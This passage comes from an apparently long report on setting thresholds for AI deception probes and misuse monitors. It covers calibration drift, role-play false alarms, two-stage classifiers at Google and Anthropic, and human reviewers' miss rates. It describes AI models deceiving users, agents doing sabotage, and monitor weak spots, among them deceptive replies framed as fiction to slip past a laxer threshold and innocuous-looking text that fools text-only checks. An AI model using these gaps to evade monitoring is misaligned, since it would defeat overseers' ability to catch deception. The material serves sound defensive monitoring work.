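| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

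The overshoot is too large for the small calibration set to explain. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would push the rate above about 9 percent only one time in 20, and all eight of the probe's rates are higher than that. On ToxicChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model went over 5 percent, and 16 went over 9 percent. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Another detector, MTK, had fewer false positives when calibrated on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts than with the Dolly threshold, so the source of the calibration prompts mattered more than their number.

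The training data probably explains part of the problem. The probe's harmless training examples included 300 other Dolly prompts, and Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts. The 95th percentile of the Dolly scores was therefore too low a threshold for real traffic.

With the ToxicChat thresholds, the probe's false-positive rate at the one percent budget was between 0.4 and 1.2 percent, so recalibration worked. But much of the earlier recall had come from flagging too many prompts. At an actual false-positive rate of about 5 percent, the probe caught 40 to 71 percent of attacks instead of 77 to 95 percent, and at about 1 percent it caught 19 to 42 percent. These figures are averages, and results were worse for SAA, a family of attacks that add a specially constructed string of text to a harmful request. The one percent threshold caught none of the SAA attacks on any of the four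 models, even on Mistral, where the AUROC for this family was 0.968.

A small error in the threshold can change recall greatly. With MTK on Llama-2, raising the false-positive rate from 5.4 to 7.6 percent increased the share of SAA attacks caught from 11 to 100 percent.

Suppose a deception probe's threshold were set for a 1 percent false-positive rate, but the actual rate were 2.5 to 4 times the target, as it was for the jailbreak probe on ToxicChat. A company with a million transcripts a day would then have 25,000 to 40,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. At five minutes each, it would need about 260 to 420 reviewers instead of 104. The factor could be larger at 1 percent than at 5 percent, because a shift in scores has a greater proportional effect further out in the tail. If benign scores follow a normal distribution and real traffic raises them all by the same amount, a shift that raises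 a 5 percent false-positive rate to between 12.4 and 19.8 percent would raise a 1 percent rate to between 3.3 and 6.3 percent.

### A larger overshoot in phishing detection

Phishing filters can exceed their target false-positive rates by even more. Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *CyberCane*, calibrated trained classifiers to flag 1 percent of legitimate messages in older public collections of email. On a newer collection, the same classifiers flagged 20.2 to 22.9 percent. At that rate, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. Across three sources of calibration mail, the overshoot ranged from 9 to 94 times the target.

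The classifiers could still tell phishing from legitimate mail when the researchers chose thresholds on the new mail. The old thresholds failed because the legitimate mail had changed. Having a language model rewrite the phishing messages did not cause a comparable problem. Even when the researchers set the threshold above the score of every legitimate email in their validation set, the classifiers flagged 8.9 percent of the new legitimate mail. An organisation that can calibrate on its own labelled mail stays near its false-positive budget, but privacy rules often make such mail hard to collect. Companies that want to calibrate deception probes on private conversations may face the same obstacle.

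Hakim and colleagues reduced the overshoot by scoring each email mainly on its similarity to known phishing, so that legitimate mail affects only the threshold. This lowered the false-positive rate to 5.4 percent, with 86.4 percent recall. A deception probe could use the same idea, but it might help less. Phishing looks similar across organisations because one campaign reaches many inboxes, while a model's deceptive reports may depend much more on the task.

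### What applies to deception probes

Deception probes are calibrated the same way as jailbreak detectors, and the calibration fails in the same way. A threshold set at a percentile of one benign population can flag a different share of another. Cooney and colleagues calibrated their deception probes on Alpaca, which, like Dolly, is a collection of ordinary instructions and lacks much of what real users do with a chatbot. If a probe's training data contains honest examples from the same collection, the threshold could be too low for the same reason as with Dolly.

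The overshoot may be quite different in size for a deception probe. Tehabsim and colleagues' detectors judge a user's prompt, while a deception probe usually judges the model's reply. Real users often make borderline or crude requests without attempting a jailbreak, and those prompts may score high on a jailbreak detector without affecting a deception probe's score. The false-positive rate can also be lower than intended. On Mistral, one detector flagged 2.6 percent of ToxicChat and 1.6 percent of WildChat at the nominal 5 percent threshold. If a deception probe's rate fell like this, reviewers would save time, but the probe would miss more deception than expected.

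The labels in the jailbreak test are imperfect too. An automatic process determined which WildChat prompts were labelled harmless, so some apparent false alarms may have been correct. Deception would be harder to label because a reviewer may need to know what the model believed.

### Honest transcripts that resemble deception

A deception probe's false alarms are likely to be concentrated in honest transcripts that resemble deceptive ones, such as role-play, where a model says false things without necessarily trying to mislead anyone. To study this, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them in character as people such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count a false answer in character as a lie, because the user receives the same misinformation whatever the model's reason for giving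 it. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to separate true from false answers under a persona prompt, which by that definition is poor detection. A company that runs a storytelling service would probably count the same false answers as benign, so a probe that did well on this test would raise false alarms on much of the company's traffic.

Von Klinski and colleagues also built three tests to find out what the probes respond to besides truth. In one, the model is told to give the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones, so a probe that has learned to detect disobedience will flag the correct answer as the lie. In another, earlier examples make a wrong answer more likely than the right one. In the third, the wrong answer matches the private belief of the character the model is playing. All eight probes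 failed at least one test. In ordinary traffic, a probe with these weaknesses might flag honest replies that ignore a formatting request or are merely unusual.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), in which Natarajan and colleagues published their targeted training pairs, describes real errors of this kind. Their baseline probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, perhaps because the probe treats honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained on overt lies scored that answer as honest.

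An operator has to decide how to classify fiction before setting a threshold. Smith and colleagues point out that fictional text may not count as false, so it is unclear how even a well-calibrated falsehood detector should score it. If 5 percent of a company's traffic is role-play and the probe flags a third of it, classifying role-play as benign adds about 1.7 percentage points to the false-positive rate, more than the one percent budget.

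A change of writing style can also degrade a probe's performance. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3 models instructed either to answer factual questions honestly or to lie. The AUROC on plain answers was at least 0.998. Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, such as pirate, robot and formal academic. The average AUROC fell to 0.76 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.49, no better than chance, for the 27-billion-parameter model. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the AUROC on the other four averaged 0.98 for both models.

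Kumar concludes that the collapse came from narrow training data, but for the larger model, the choice of layer seems to matter more. Kumar selected a different layer for the second experiment, and at that layer the probe trained only on plain answers already had an average AUROC of 0.92 on the four unseen styles. Adding styles to the training data raised that average by only about 0.06.

The AUROCs in this test do not indicate a false-positive rate, because they compare honest and deceptive answers in the same style. Suppose that writing like a pirate raises the scores of both honest and deceptive answers by one standard deviation. The AUROC stays the same, but if honest scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1 percent of plain honest answers will flag about 9 percent of honest answers written like a pirate.

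Kumar also found that the probes respond to the instruction to lie even when the model doesn't follow it. In 29 to 41 percent of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have given the correct answer, and the probes separated these examples from honest ones just as well as they separated successful lies. Some real system prompts tell a model to play a role or withhold information. If those instructions produce similar activations, honest replies could trigger the probe.

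Long agent runs are another source of false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the general question of whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for worked on SHADE-Arena, where runs by Qwen3.5-397B averaged 31 steps. The same question produced too many false alarms on BashArena, where the model's runs averaged about 66 steps, possibly because an honest agent that takes dozens of administrative steps will usually have done something the user didn't literally request, such as installing a missing package. If so, "No" is a false answer, and the probe may correctly detect a falsehood even though the agent has deceived nobody.

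### How many benign examples a threshold needs

Even if new traffic exactly resembles the old, a threshold from a small sample can miss its target. Suppose an operator scores n benign items, sets the threshold at the k-th highest score and flags anything above it. A new benign item is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, and k of those places are above the threshold. Averaged over possible calibration sets, the false-positive rate is therefore

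expected false-positive rate = k / (n + 1)

With 200 examples and a budget of 5 percent, the threshold is based on k = 10 extreme scores. The true false-positive rate varies between calibration sets, following a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, where n is the number of examples. Its standard deviation is about 1/√k times its mean. The precision of the threshold therefore depends mainly on k, and a large sample helps little if the budget is so small that k stays low.

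| Benign examples | Budget | k | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 10 | 2.4% to 8.4% |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 0.005% to 0.017% |

An experiment with a watermark detector, which looks for a hidden statistical mark in a model's output, agrees with the formula. In *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026) used 200 of 1,000 unmarked responses to set a threshold with a target false-positive rate of 5 percent, then tested it on the other 800. Across 20 random splits, the measured rates ranged from 2.38 to 8.62 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.82 percentage points. The formula predicts about 1.7 points, including the sampling error from the 800 test responses. In another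 of their calibrations, a 1 percent target produced a measured rate of 2.13 percent.

Demonstrating a lower false-positive rate takes more benign examples. If an operator tests a fixed threshold on 30,000 benign items and finds no false alarms, the operator can be 95 percent confident, by the rule of three, that the rate is below 0.01 percent. Reaching the same conclusion takes about 47,000 items if there is one false alarm and about 63,000 if there are two.

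The operator could also set the threshold at the highest score among 30,000 benign items. This gives the same 95 percent confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.01 percent. But the expected rate would be only about 0.003 percent, so the threshold would be stricter than the budget requires and would catch less deception.

These numbers assume independent examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues' 16,896 benign steps for one agent come from at most 700 runs. Steps in the same run often resemble each other, so these steps determine the threshold less precisely than 16,896 unrelated steps would. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. When Hakim and colleagues split their newer email collection at random, 96 percent of test emails belonged to the same family of rewrites as at least one training email. An operator should therefore sample from many users and tasks instead of taking thousands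 of turns from a few long conversations.

More calibration examples don't help if they come from the wrong source. The statistical guarantee on the false-positive rate requires calibration items and future items to be exchangeable, meaning they differ only by chance. A threshold set on a million Dolly prompts would be very precise for Dolly prompts but could still flag several times too many prompts from real users.

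### Calibrating on unlabelled traffic

The easiest way to get representative examples is to use recent traffic without checking it for deception. The operator then sets a threshold that flags a share α of all the traffic, some of which is deceptive. The real alerts and the false ones together make up that share:

α = πR + (1 − π)F

Counting true alerts toward the alert budget barely changes the false-positive rate when the base rate of deception is far below the budget. With a base rate of 0.01 percent, a budget of 1 percent and a recall of 95 percent, true alerts take up 0.0095 percentage points of the budget. The false-positive rate is then 0.99 percent instead of 1 percent, a difference far smaller than the sampling error in most calibration sets.

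When the budget is no larger than the base rate, the deceptive items can fill all of it. Since F can't be negative, the equation implies

R ≤ α / π

Suppose the target false-positive rate and the rate of deception are both 0.01 percent, and the calibration set has 100,000 transcripts, ten of them deceptive. The operator intends to allow about ten false alarms, but the threshold allows only ten alerts of any kind. Each benign transcript among the top ten displaces a deceptive one, so the deceptive transcripts have helped raise the threshold above some of their own scores. If benign and deceptive scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, a probe that would catch 95 percent of deception when calibrated only on benign transcripts would catch about 88 percent when calibrated on this set. It would also raise only about half as many alerts, most of them real, which some operators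 might prefer but this one did not choose.

The loss is severe if deception is more common than the operator thinks. If the base rate is 0.1 percent, a threshold set to flag 0.01 percent of unlabelled traffic can catch at most a tenth of the deception, even with a perfect probe. A one percent budget could also be too small for some kinds of deception. At the 1.6 percent deception rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2, recall could not exceed 62.5 percent. A temporary surge can cause the same problem. If a faulty update makes many replies deceptive during the week the operator sets the threshold, the operator would be counting those replies as normal.

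When the threshold is very strict, reviewers can often correct for deceptive transcripts in the calibration set with little work, because only the highest scores matter. With 100,000 transcripts and a false-positive limit of 0.01 percent, or ten transcripts, they could read the 30 highest-scoring transcripts, remove the deceptive ones and set the threshold at the tenth-highest remaining score. At five minutes per transcript, the reading takes two and a half hours. If they mistake a deceptive transcript for an honest one, it stays in the calibration set and keeps the threshold too high.

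### Recalibration, separate thresholds and audits

The jailbreak and phishing results both support calibrating on the traffic the monitor will see. A company with a new product has no such traffic yet. It would probably do better to calibrate on real conversations from another product than on curated instructions, since thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly.

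After launch, the operator can detect drift early by tracking the share of transcripts flagged. When deception is rare, this share is almost equal to the false-positive rate, and measuring it requires no labels. A threshold set for a one percent false-positive rate should flag about 100 of 10,000 transcripts, and chance will rarely move the count outside 80 to 120. If the count rises to 250, either the benign traffic has changed or deception has become much more common. Reviewers should read a sample of the new alerts before the operator raises the threshold. A system that automatically adjusts the threshold to keep the alert rate constant would hide a surge in deception.

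Changes to the monitored model or its settings can also make recalibration necessary. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes with and without the agent's earlier reasoning in the text that the probe processed. The agents' actions were the same in both cases. Keeping the reasoning lowered the AUROC by 0.13 to 0.17 for Nemotron-3 Nano and by 0.03 to 0.08 for Nemotron-3 Super. For Nemotron-3 Ultra, the AUROC changed by less than 0.02 and rose slightly for two of the four probes. An operator who changed this setting without checking the threshold could lose recall, exceed the budget or both.

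Different types of traffic may need different thresholds. Suppose a tenth of a company's traffic is fiction and role-play, and a single threshold flags 8 percent of honest transcripts there but only 0.2 percent elsewhere. The overall false-positive rate is 0.98 percent, close to a one percent target, but fiction and role-play produce more than four fifths of the false alarms. Setting a separate threshold for each type, so that each has a one percent false-positive rate, would cut the false alarms in fiction and role-play by seven eighths. It would also lower the threshold for other traffic, so the monitor would catch more deception there with about the same total number of alerts.

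With a higher threshold for fiction, the probe misses more deception there. A deceptive model might exploit this by presenting its reply as a story, so the company should assign each reply's type based on something the model can't influence, such as which product the user opened. Each type also needs its own calibration set. If the company splits 1,000 examples evenly among ten types, each type's threshold for a one percent false-positive rate depends on the single highest of 100 scores.

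Neither remedy makes the probe better at telling honest fiction from deception. The developer has to retrain it on difficult honest examples to do that, and improving one case can make others worse. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks, then recalibrated. On Llama-3, recall for SAA rose from 0.2 to 100 percent, while average recall for the other families fell from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. On Mistral, recall fell from 43.8 to 32.4 percent for SAA and from an average of 47.2 to 9.5 percent for the others. A linear probe may respond differently, since MTK compares prompts with stored examples, but the operator would still have to set a new threshold after retraining and measure recall again for each kind of deception.

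Reviewers can find deception that a stricter threshold missed by auditing unflagged transcripts. Reading these at random is slow, so it helps to concentrate on transcripts that scored just below the threshold. The best probe on the Qwen3.5-397B agent caught 73 percent of sabotage steps at a one percent false-positive rate and 83 percent at two percent. If the same rates held for whole transcripts, and 100 in a million were deceptive, the 10,000 transcripts between those two thresholds would contain about ten deceptive ones. Reviewers would find one for every 1,000 they read, which takes 83 hours at about five minutes each. About 17 deceptive transcripts would score below both thresholds, and finding one of those by random reading would take about 4,800 hours.

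## Deployed monitors: second checks and human reviewers

Google and Anthropic have both described probes built for live traffic, and both got their best results by sending suspicious items to a language model for a second check. The probes look for misuse by users, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a weapon. No developer appears to have published an account of deploying a deception probe, so these two systems are the closest guide to how one might work in practice.

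### Google's probes for cyber misuse

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google used their findings when it added misuse probes to its public Gemini products.

They chose the threshold with the lowest weighted sum of errors on a validation set, rather than starting from a one percent budget. The weights were 50 on the false-positive rate for ordinary prompts and 5 on the share of attacks missed. At the best threshold, a small rise in the false-positive rate therefore raises recall by ten times as much, so a score at the threshold is ten times as common among attacks as among ordinary prompts. By the cost rule given earlier, if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, this threshold is right when a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

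Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which by the same reasoning makes a miss only 200 times as bad as a false alarm. With that weight, one of their probes flagged 0.11 percent of ordinary prompts, compared with 0.5 percent under the later weight, but missed 41 percent of multi-turn attacks, compared with 32 percent. They decided this was too many misses and changed the weight.

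The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe they selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt.

| | Linear probe (mean) | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, very long | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Security conversations over several turns | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
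| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Rewritten as part of a story | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The method of combining token scores matters a lot for very long prompts. The ordinary ones average more than 900,000 tokens and are mostly code. The linear probe averages the token scores, and it missed almost every attack hidden in a very long prompt. One probe that relies on the highest token scores flagged 1.12 percent of ordinary short prompts but 82 percent of ordinary long ones. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which works much better at both lengths. Designers of a deception probe for long agent runs would face the same choice.

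Kramár and colleagues then combined the selected probe with Flash. The probe classifies a prompt alone when its score is very low or very high, and Flash classifies the rest. The combination had its lowest error when Flash classified about 8 percent of prompts, although an appendix to the paper gives the share as about 3 percent. They report that such a combination can be more accurate than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

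Trusting the probe's highest scores without a second check would be risky when deception is rare. If 0.1 percent of honest transcripts scored above the upper limit, a company with a million transcripts a day would get about 1,000 false alarms daily from those scores. At a base rate of 0.01 percent, it would get at most 100 correct alerts. It would be safer to send every alert to the second check.

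### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic's system works more like this. It blocks attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe its two stages. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it writes, and averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one accidental spike does not raise an alarm. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is

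final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a one-month trial on live traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent. Per million exchanges, that is 55,000 second checks and 500 flags, so the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 cases it received.

The 0.05 percent is the share of all traffic that was flagged, real attacks included, so it doesn't give the precision. At that rate, the system flags 500 of every million exchanges. If 100 of those million were real attacks and the system caught them all, 100 of the 500 flags would be correct. If only one were a real attack and the system caught it, the other 499 flags would be false alarms.

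Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system's refusal rate is 87 percent lower than the original system's 0.38 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues list a rate of 0.073 percent for the version of the older design that they tested, which would make the drop about a third. The reduction in compute is larger, since the new system needs about one fortieth as much as a single classifier that reads every exchange.

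The evidence on recall comes from people paid to break the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. This is a hard test for a misuse monitor, but deception probes have no easy equivalent, because hired attackers can't reproduce a model's own hidden intentions.

With a second check in place, the operator of a deception probe could also set the first threshold lower. Cunningham and colleagues did this in an earlier version of their system, which used two language-model classifiers. They set the first to flag the vast majority of known attacks and accepted that it would send about 10 percent of traffic to the second. The best probe on the Qwen3.5-397B agent caught 73 percent of sabotage steps at a one percent false-positive rate and 93.6 percent at five percent.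 Suppose the same rates held for transcripts, 100 in a million transcripts a day were deceptive, and the second check confirmed 90 percent of the deceptive transcripts it received and 1 percent of the false alarms. Raising the first check's false-positive rate from one to five percent would then increase the number of deceptive transcripts caught each day from 66 to 84. The false alarms remaining after the second check would rise from 100 to 500, and that check would have to read about 50,000 transcripts a day instead of 10,000.

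### Monitors on developers' own agents

Developers look for deception in the agents they use internally, but the monitors they have described in most detail are language models that read transcripts. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor sent human reviewers about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in five months, or six or seven a day. Many came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported themselves. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so it is weak evidence that the monitor catches well-hidden deception.

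Anthropic's monitors raise far more flags. According to figures that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles from the company's own reports, they flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. Software filters and summarises them, and people read about 50. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, so the number of flags may grow.

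At those rates, Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If 0.01 percent were deceptive, that would be 5,000 to 10,000 transcripts, and reviewers who read 50 could confirm at most 1 percent of them. Finding one example may be enough to uncover a widespread problem. But reviewers see a rare and serious case only if the automated filters rank it near the top, so the filters' accuracy matters more than the reviewers'.

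### How much a second check helps

Take the company with a million transcripts a day, 100 of them deceptive. The probe has a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, so it raises 95 real alerts and 9,999 false ones. A language model with a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent then reads each flagged transcript. If the two checks make their errors independently, the model confirms 85 or 86 of the real alerts and about 100 of the false ones. Precision rises from 0.94 percent to 46 percent, and two or three people could read the remaining 185 or so alerts a day.

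In terms of odds, each check multiplies the odds of deception by its own likelihood ratio:

odds that a confirmed alert is real = π / (1 − π) × R₁ / F₁ × R₂ / F₂

Here R₂ and F₂ are the shares of the first check's real and false alerts that the second check confirms. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9,999 by the two ratios, 95 and 90, gives odds of about 0.86 to 1.

F₂ is easy to get wrong. A second check with a false-positive rate of 1 percent on ordinary traffic may confirm more than 1 percent of the probe's false alarms, because something in those transcripts already made the probe flag them. The table shows how the result changes with F₂.

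| False alarms that the second check confirms | False alerts left | Real alerts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 85.5 | 46% |
| 5% | 500 | 85.5 | 15% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 85.5 | 4.1% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 85.5 | 1.7% |

At 20 percent, the second check has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 instead of 90. It still removes four fifths of the review work, but reviewers get about 2,085 alerts a day, and 24 of every 25 are false.

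Recall is 85.5 percent in every row because shared false alarms do not affect which lies the checks catch. Shared misses matter much less here than shared false alarms. If the probe catches 95 of the 100 deceptive transcripts and the language model would catch 90, the number that both catch must be between 85 and 90.

### When both checks make the same mistake

Role-play is a likely source of shared false alarms. Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a con artist sells a fake painting, and the model writes false statements in the con artist's voice. The probe may flag these statements because the model represents them as false, and a language model reading the transcript may flag them because a character is lying. The statements are false, but both flags are false alarms because the user asked for them. Kumar suggests using probes that respond to instructions to deceive as "intent monitors",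 with another method to check the output. In this scene, a check of the output would also find false statements.

A small share of role-play can make two checks raise many of the same false alarms. Suppose 1 percent of honest transcripts are role-play, and each check flags 45 percent of those and 0.56 percent of the rest. Each check then has an overall false-positive rate of 1 percent. Even if the checks are independent within role-play and within the rest, the second will also flag about 20 percent of the first one's false alarms, nearly all of them role-play.

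Google's results show the same pattern with measured rates. Both the selected probe and Flash did well on ordinary prompts and much worse on harmless security questions. If security questions made up 1 percent of short harmless prompts, the probe would flag 0.76 percent of all harmless prompts and Flash 0.44 percent. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 33 prompts in a million flagged by both. Multiplying the rates separately for each kind of prompt, then taking the weighted average, gives 115 in a million, of which 82 percent are security questions. Both checks also missed many attacks that Kramár and colleagues had rewritten as stories, so fiction can lead two checks to miss the same attack.

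The overlap appears even larger in Anthropic's figures. A single classifier reading all the traffic refused 0.038 percent of production queries. A version with two language-model classifiers refused 0.036 percent, although it sent only about a tenth of traffic to the second one. If the second classifier would have refused about 0.038 percent by itself, and its decisions had been unrelated to those of the first, the pair would have refused about 0.004 percent. Some of the refused queries may have been real attacks, which both classifiers should flag, and the single classifier came from an older model. Still, multiplying the two classifiers' false-positive rates would probably have greatly underestimated the pair's false-positive rate.

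A probe and a language model may share fewer mistakes than two language models do, since one reads activations and the other reads text. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. But they measured this on jailbreak attempts, so the result is mainly evidence about missed attacks. Two checks could miss different attacks and still raise false alarms on the same harmless chemistry questions.

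An operator can measure how much the second check's false alarms overlap with the probe's by having reviewers label a sample of the probe's alerts, then running the second check on the false ones. Out of 500 false alarms, an independent check with a one percent error rate would wrongly confirm about 5, while one that shares the probe's weaknesses might confirm 100. The operator can reduce the overlap by giving the second check information that the probe lacks, such as the system prompt that set up a game, the product the user opened or the log of what an agent's tools returned.

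### Lies that a reader cannot see

A second check can also wrongly clear a real alert. A model that denies a hidden goal can write exactly what an honest model would, so a reviewer who sees only the transcript has no reason to confirm the alert. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* warns that models may learn to write innocuous-sounding text, which makes outputs alone an unreliable basis for monitoring. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes can catch some deception that the text doesn't reveal. That advantage is lost if a text-only check makes the final decision.

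Suppose 40 of the 95 deceptive transcripts that the probe catches contain lies of this kind. If the language model clears all 40 and confirms 90 percent of the other 55, the company finds 49 or 50 deceptive transcripts, instead of the 85 or 86 it would find if the model confirmed 90 percent of all 95. The company's records would list the 40 as false alarms. Retraining the probe on those records would teach it to ignore the lies that only a probe can find.

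Anthropic's formula partly addresses this problem by averaging the second check's score with the probe's. Suppose positive scores mean suspicion and the system flags anything above zero. If the probe gives a score of 4 and the text classifier gives −2, the final score is 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 2, or 1.3, and the item stays flagged. The drawback is that averaging also preserves a confident mistake by the probe. Another option is to test strong probe alerts further even when the text looks innocent, for example by rerunning the task without the pressure to see whether the model's answer changes.

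### People looking for rare targets

Many monitoring plans end with a person reading the remaining alerts, and the calculations so far have mostly assumed that this person is always right. Psychologists have studied a similar task, searching images for a target that is rarely there. They call the share of images that contain the target its prevalence.

In the best-known experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent of targets when only 1 percent of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies also found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in baggage scans and signs of cancer in mammograms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates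 of 40 percent or more among untrained people when at most 10 percent of the images contained a target.

Training does not remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in radiologists and airport security officers. *Individual differences* gives miss rates of up to 30 percent for radiologists and up to 95 percent for baggage screeners, though these rates reflect difficult images as well as rare targets.

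Researchers have proposed several reasons why people miss rare targets. People who almost always answer "nothing there" may start to give that answer too quickly, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains. They may also demand stronger evidence before they report a target, which is like raising a probe's threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) examines such shifts across many experiments. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets at a prevalence of either 10 or 50 percent, and attributes most of the misses at low prevalence to wandering attention.

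Among the alerts a reviewer sees, the prevalence of real deception equals the monitor's precision. With the probe alone, 0.94 percent of alerts are real, which is almost the same as the prevalence in the low-prevalence condition of Wolfe and colleagues' experiment. The next table applies their miss rates to the company's reviewers. They did not test a prevalence of 4 percent, so the last row assumes the 30 percent miss rate still applies.

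| Monitor | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Share real | Assumed misses by reviewers | Deceptive transcripts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 10,094 | 95 | 0.94% | 30% | 67 |
| With an independent second check | 185 | 85.5 | 46% | 7% | 80 |
| With a second check that confirms 20% of false alarms | 2,085 | 85.5 | 4.1% | 30% | 60 |

If these rates carry over, an independent second check helps the company find more deception. The check discards nine or ten real alerts, but reviewers do better when nearly half of what they read is real. When the probe and the second check share errors, reviewers lose most of that benefit and the company finds less deception than with the probe alone, although it needs far fewer reviewers.

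The rates may not carry over to transcript review. A visual search usually takes seconds, while a reviewer spends minutes on a transcript and knows that a monitor has flagged it, which could make the reviewer more careful. But a lie in a long agent run can be much harder to recognise than a knife in a bag.

### People reading AI transcripts

No published study appears to have examined people reviewing a deception probe's alerts at a realistic precision. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) provides the nearest evidence, from three studies of people using a record of an agent's steps to check its ordinary work on a computer. With the standard display, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly changed their final accuracy.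 A company that judged its review process by its reviewers' confidence could therefore be misled.

Human reviewers also depart from the written rules. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), one reviewer rechecked 30 agent transcripts that a language model had judged for overstepping the user's request. The reviewer could not decide on two. In some of the others, the reviewer ignored file edits that seemed unimportant, although the instructions counted any edit, and the researchers concluded that the reviewer had misread the rule. The test cannot give a useful error rate because it used only one reviewer and 30 transcripts, chosen to include many positive and borderline cases. But it shows that when a monitor and a reviewer disagree, the reviewer can be the one who is wrong.

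Reviewers can also mistake honest transcripts for deceptive ones, and when most alerts are false, even a low rate of this error produces many false reports. If they wrongly confirm 1 percent of the 9,999 false alarms from the probe alone, they will report 100 honest transcripts as deceptive, along with the 67 real ones they find. Only 40 percent of the confirmed cases would be real. An estimate of the base rate from reviewed alerts would then be too high by about three quarters, despite the missed lies. A second careful reading of the 167 confirmed cases would remove most of these mistakes with little extra work, but it would not recover the 28 deceptive transcripts that reviewers had already cleared.

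Having two people read every alert could catch some of the lies that one reader would miss. If each misses 30 percent independently, both will miss only 9 percent. But two readers can make the same errors, just as two automated checks can, especially if the lie is not visible in the text. *Individual differences* describes a series of attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses in visual search. Having two people search together did not work, and neither did slowing people down. The only method that worked was to insert short bursts of trials with many targets and tell people whether they were right, but it also led to more false alarms.

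Mixing known deceptive transcripts in with the alerts is therefore more useful for measuring reviewers' performance than for improving it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did no better than having two people read each scan. Raising the prevalence to 50 percent would take about 9,900 planted transcripts a day, which would double the work. Measuring recall takes far fewer. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted cases, their true recall on such cases is probably between 60 and 79 percent, and the company can divide the number of real cases reviewers find by 0.7 to estimate how many were among the alerts. The planted lies have to be as hard to recognise as real ones, or the measured recall will be too high.

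## The recall that safety claims require

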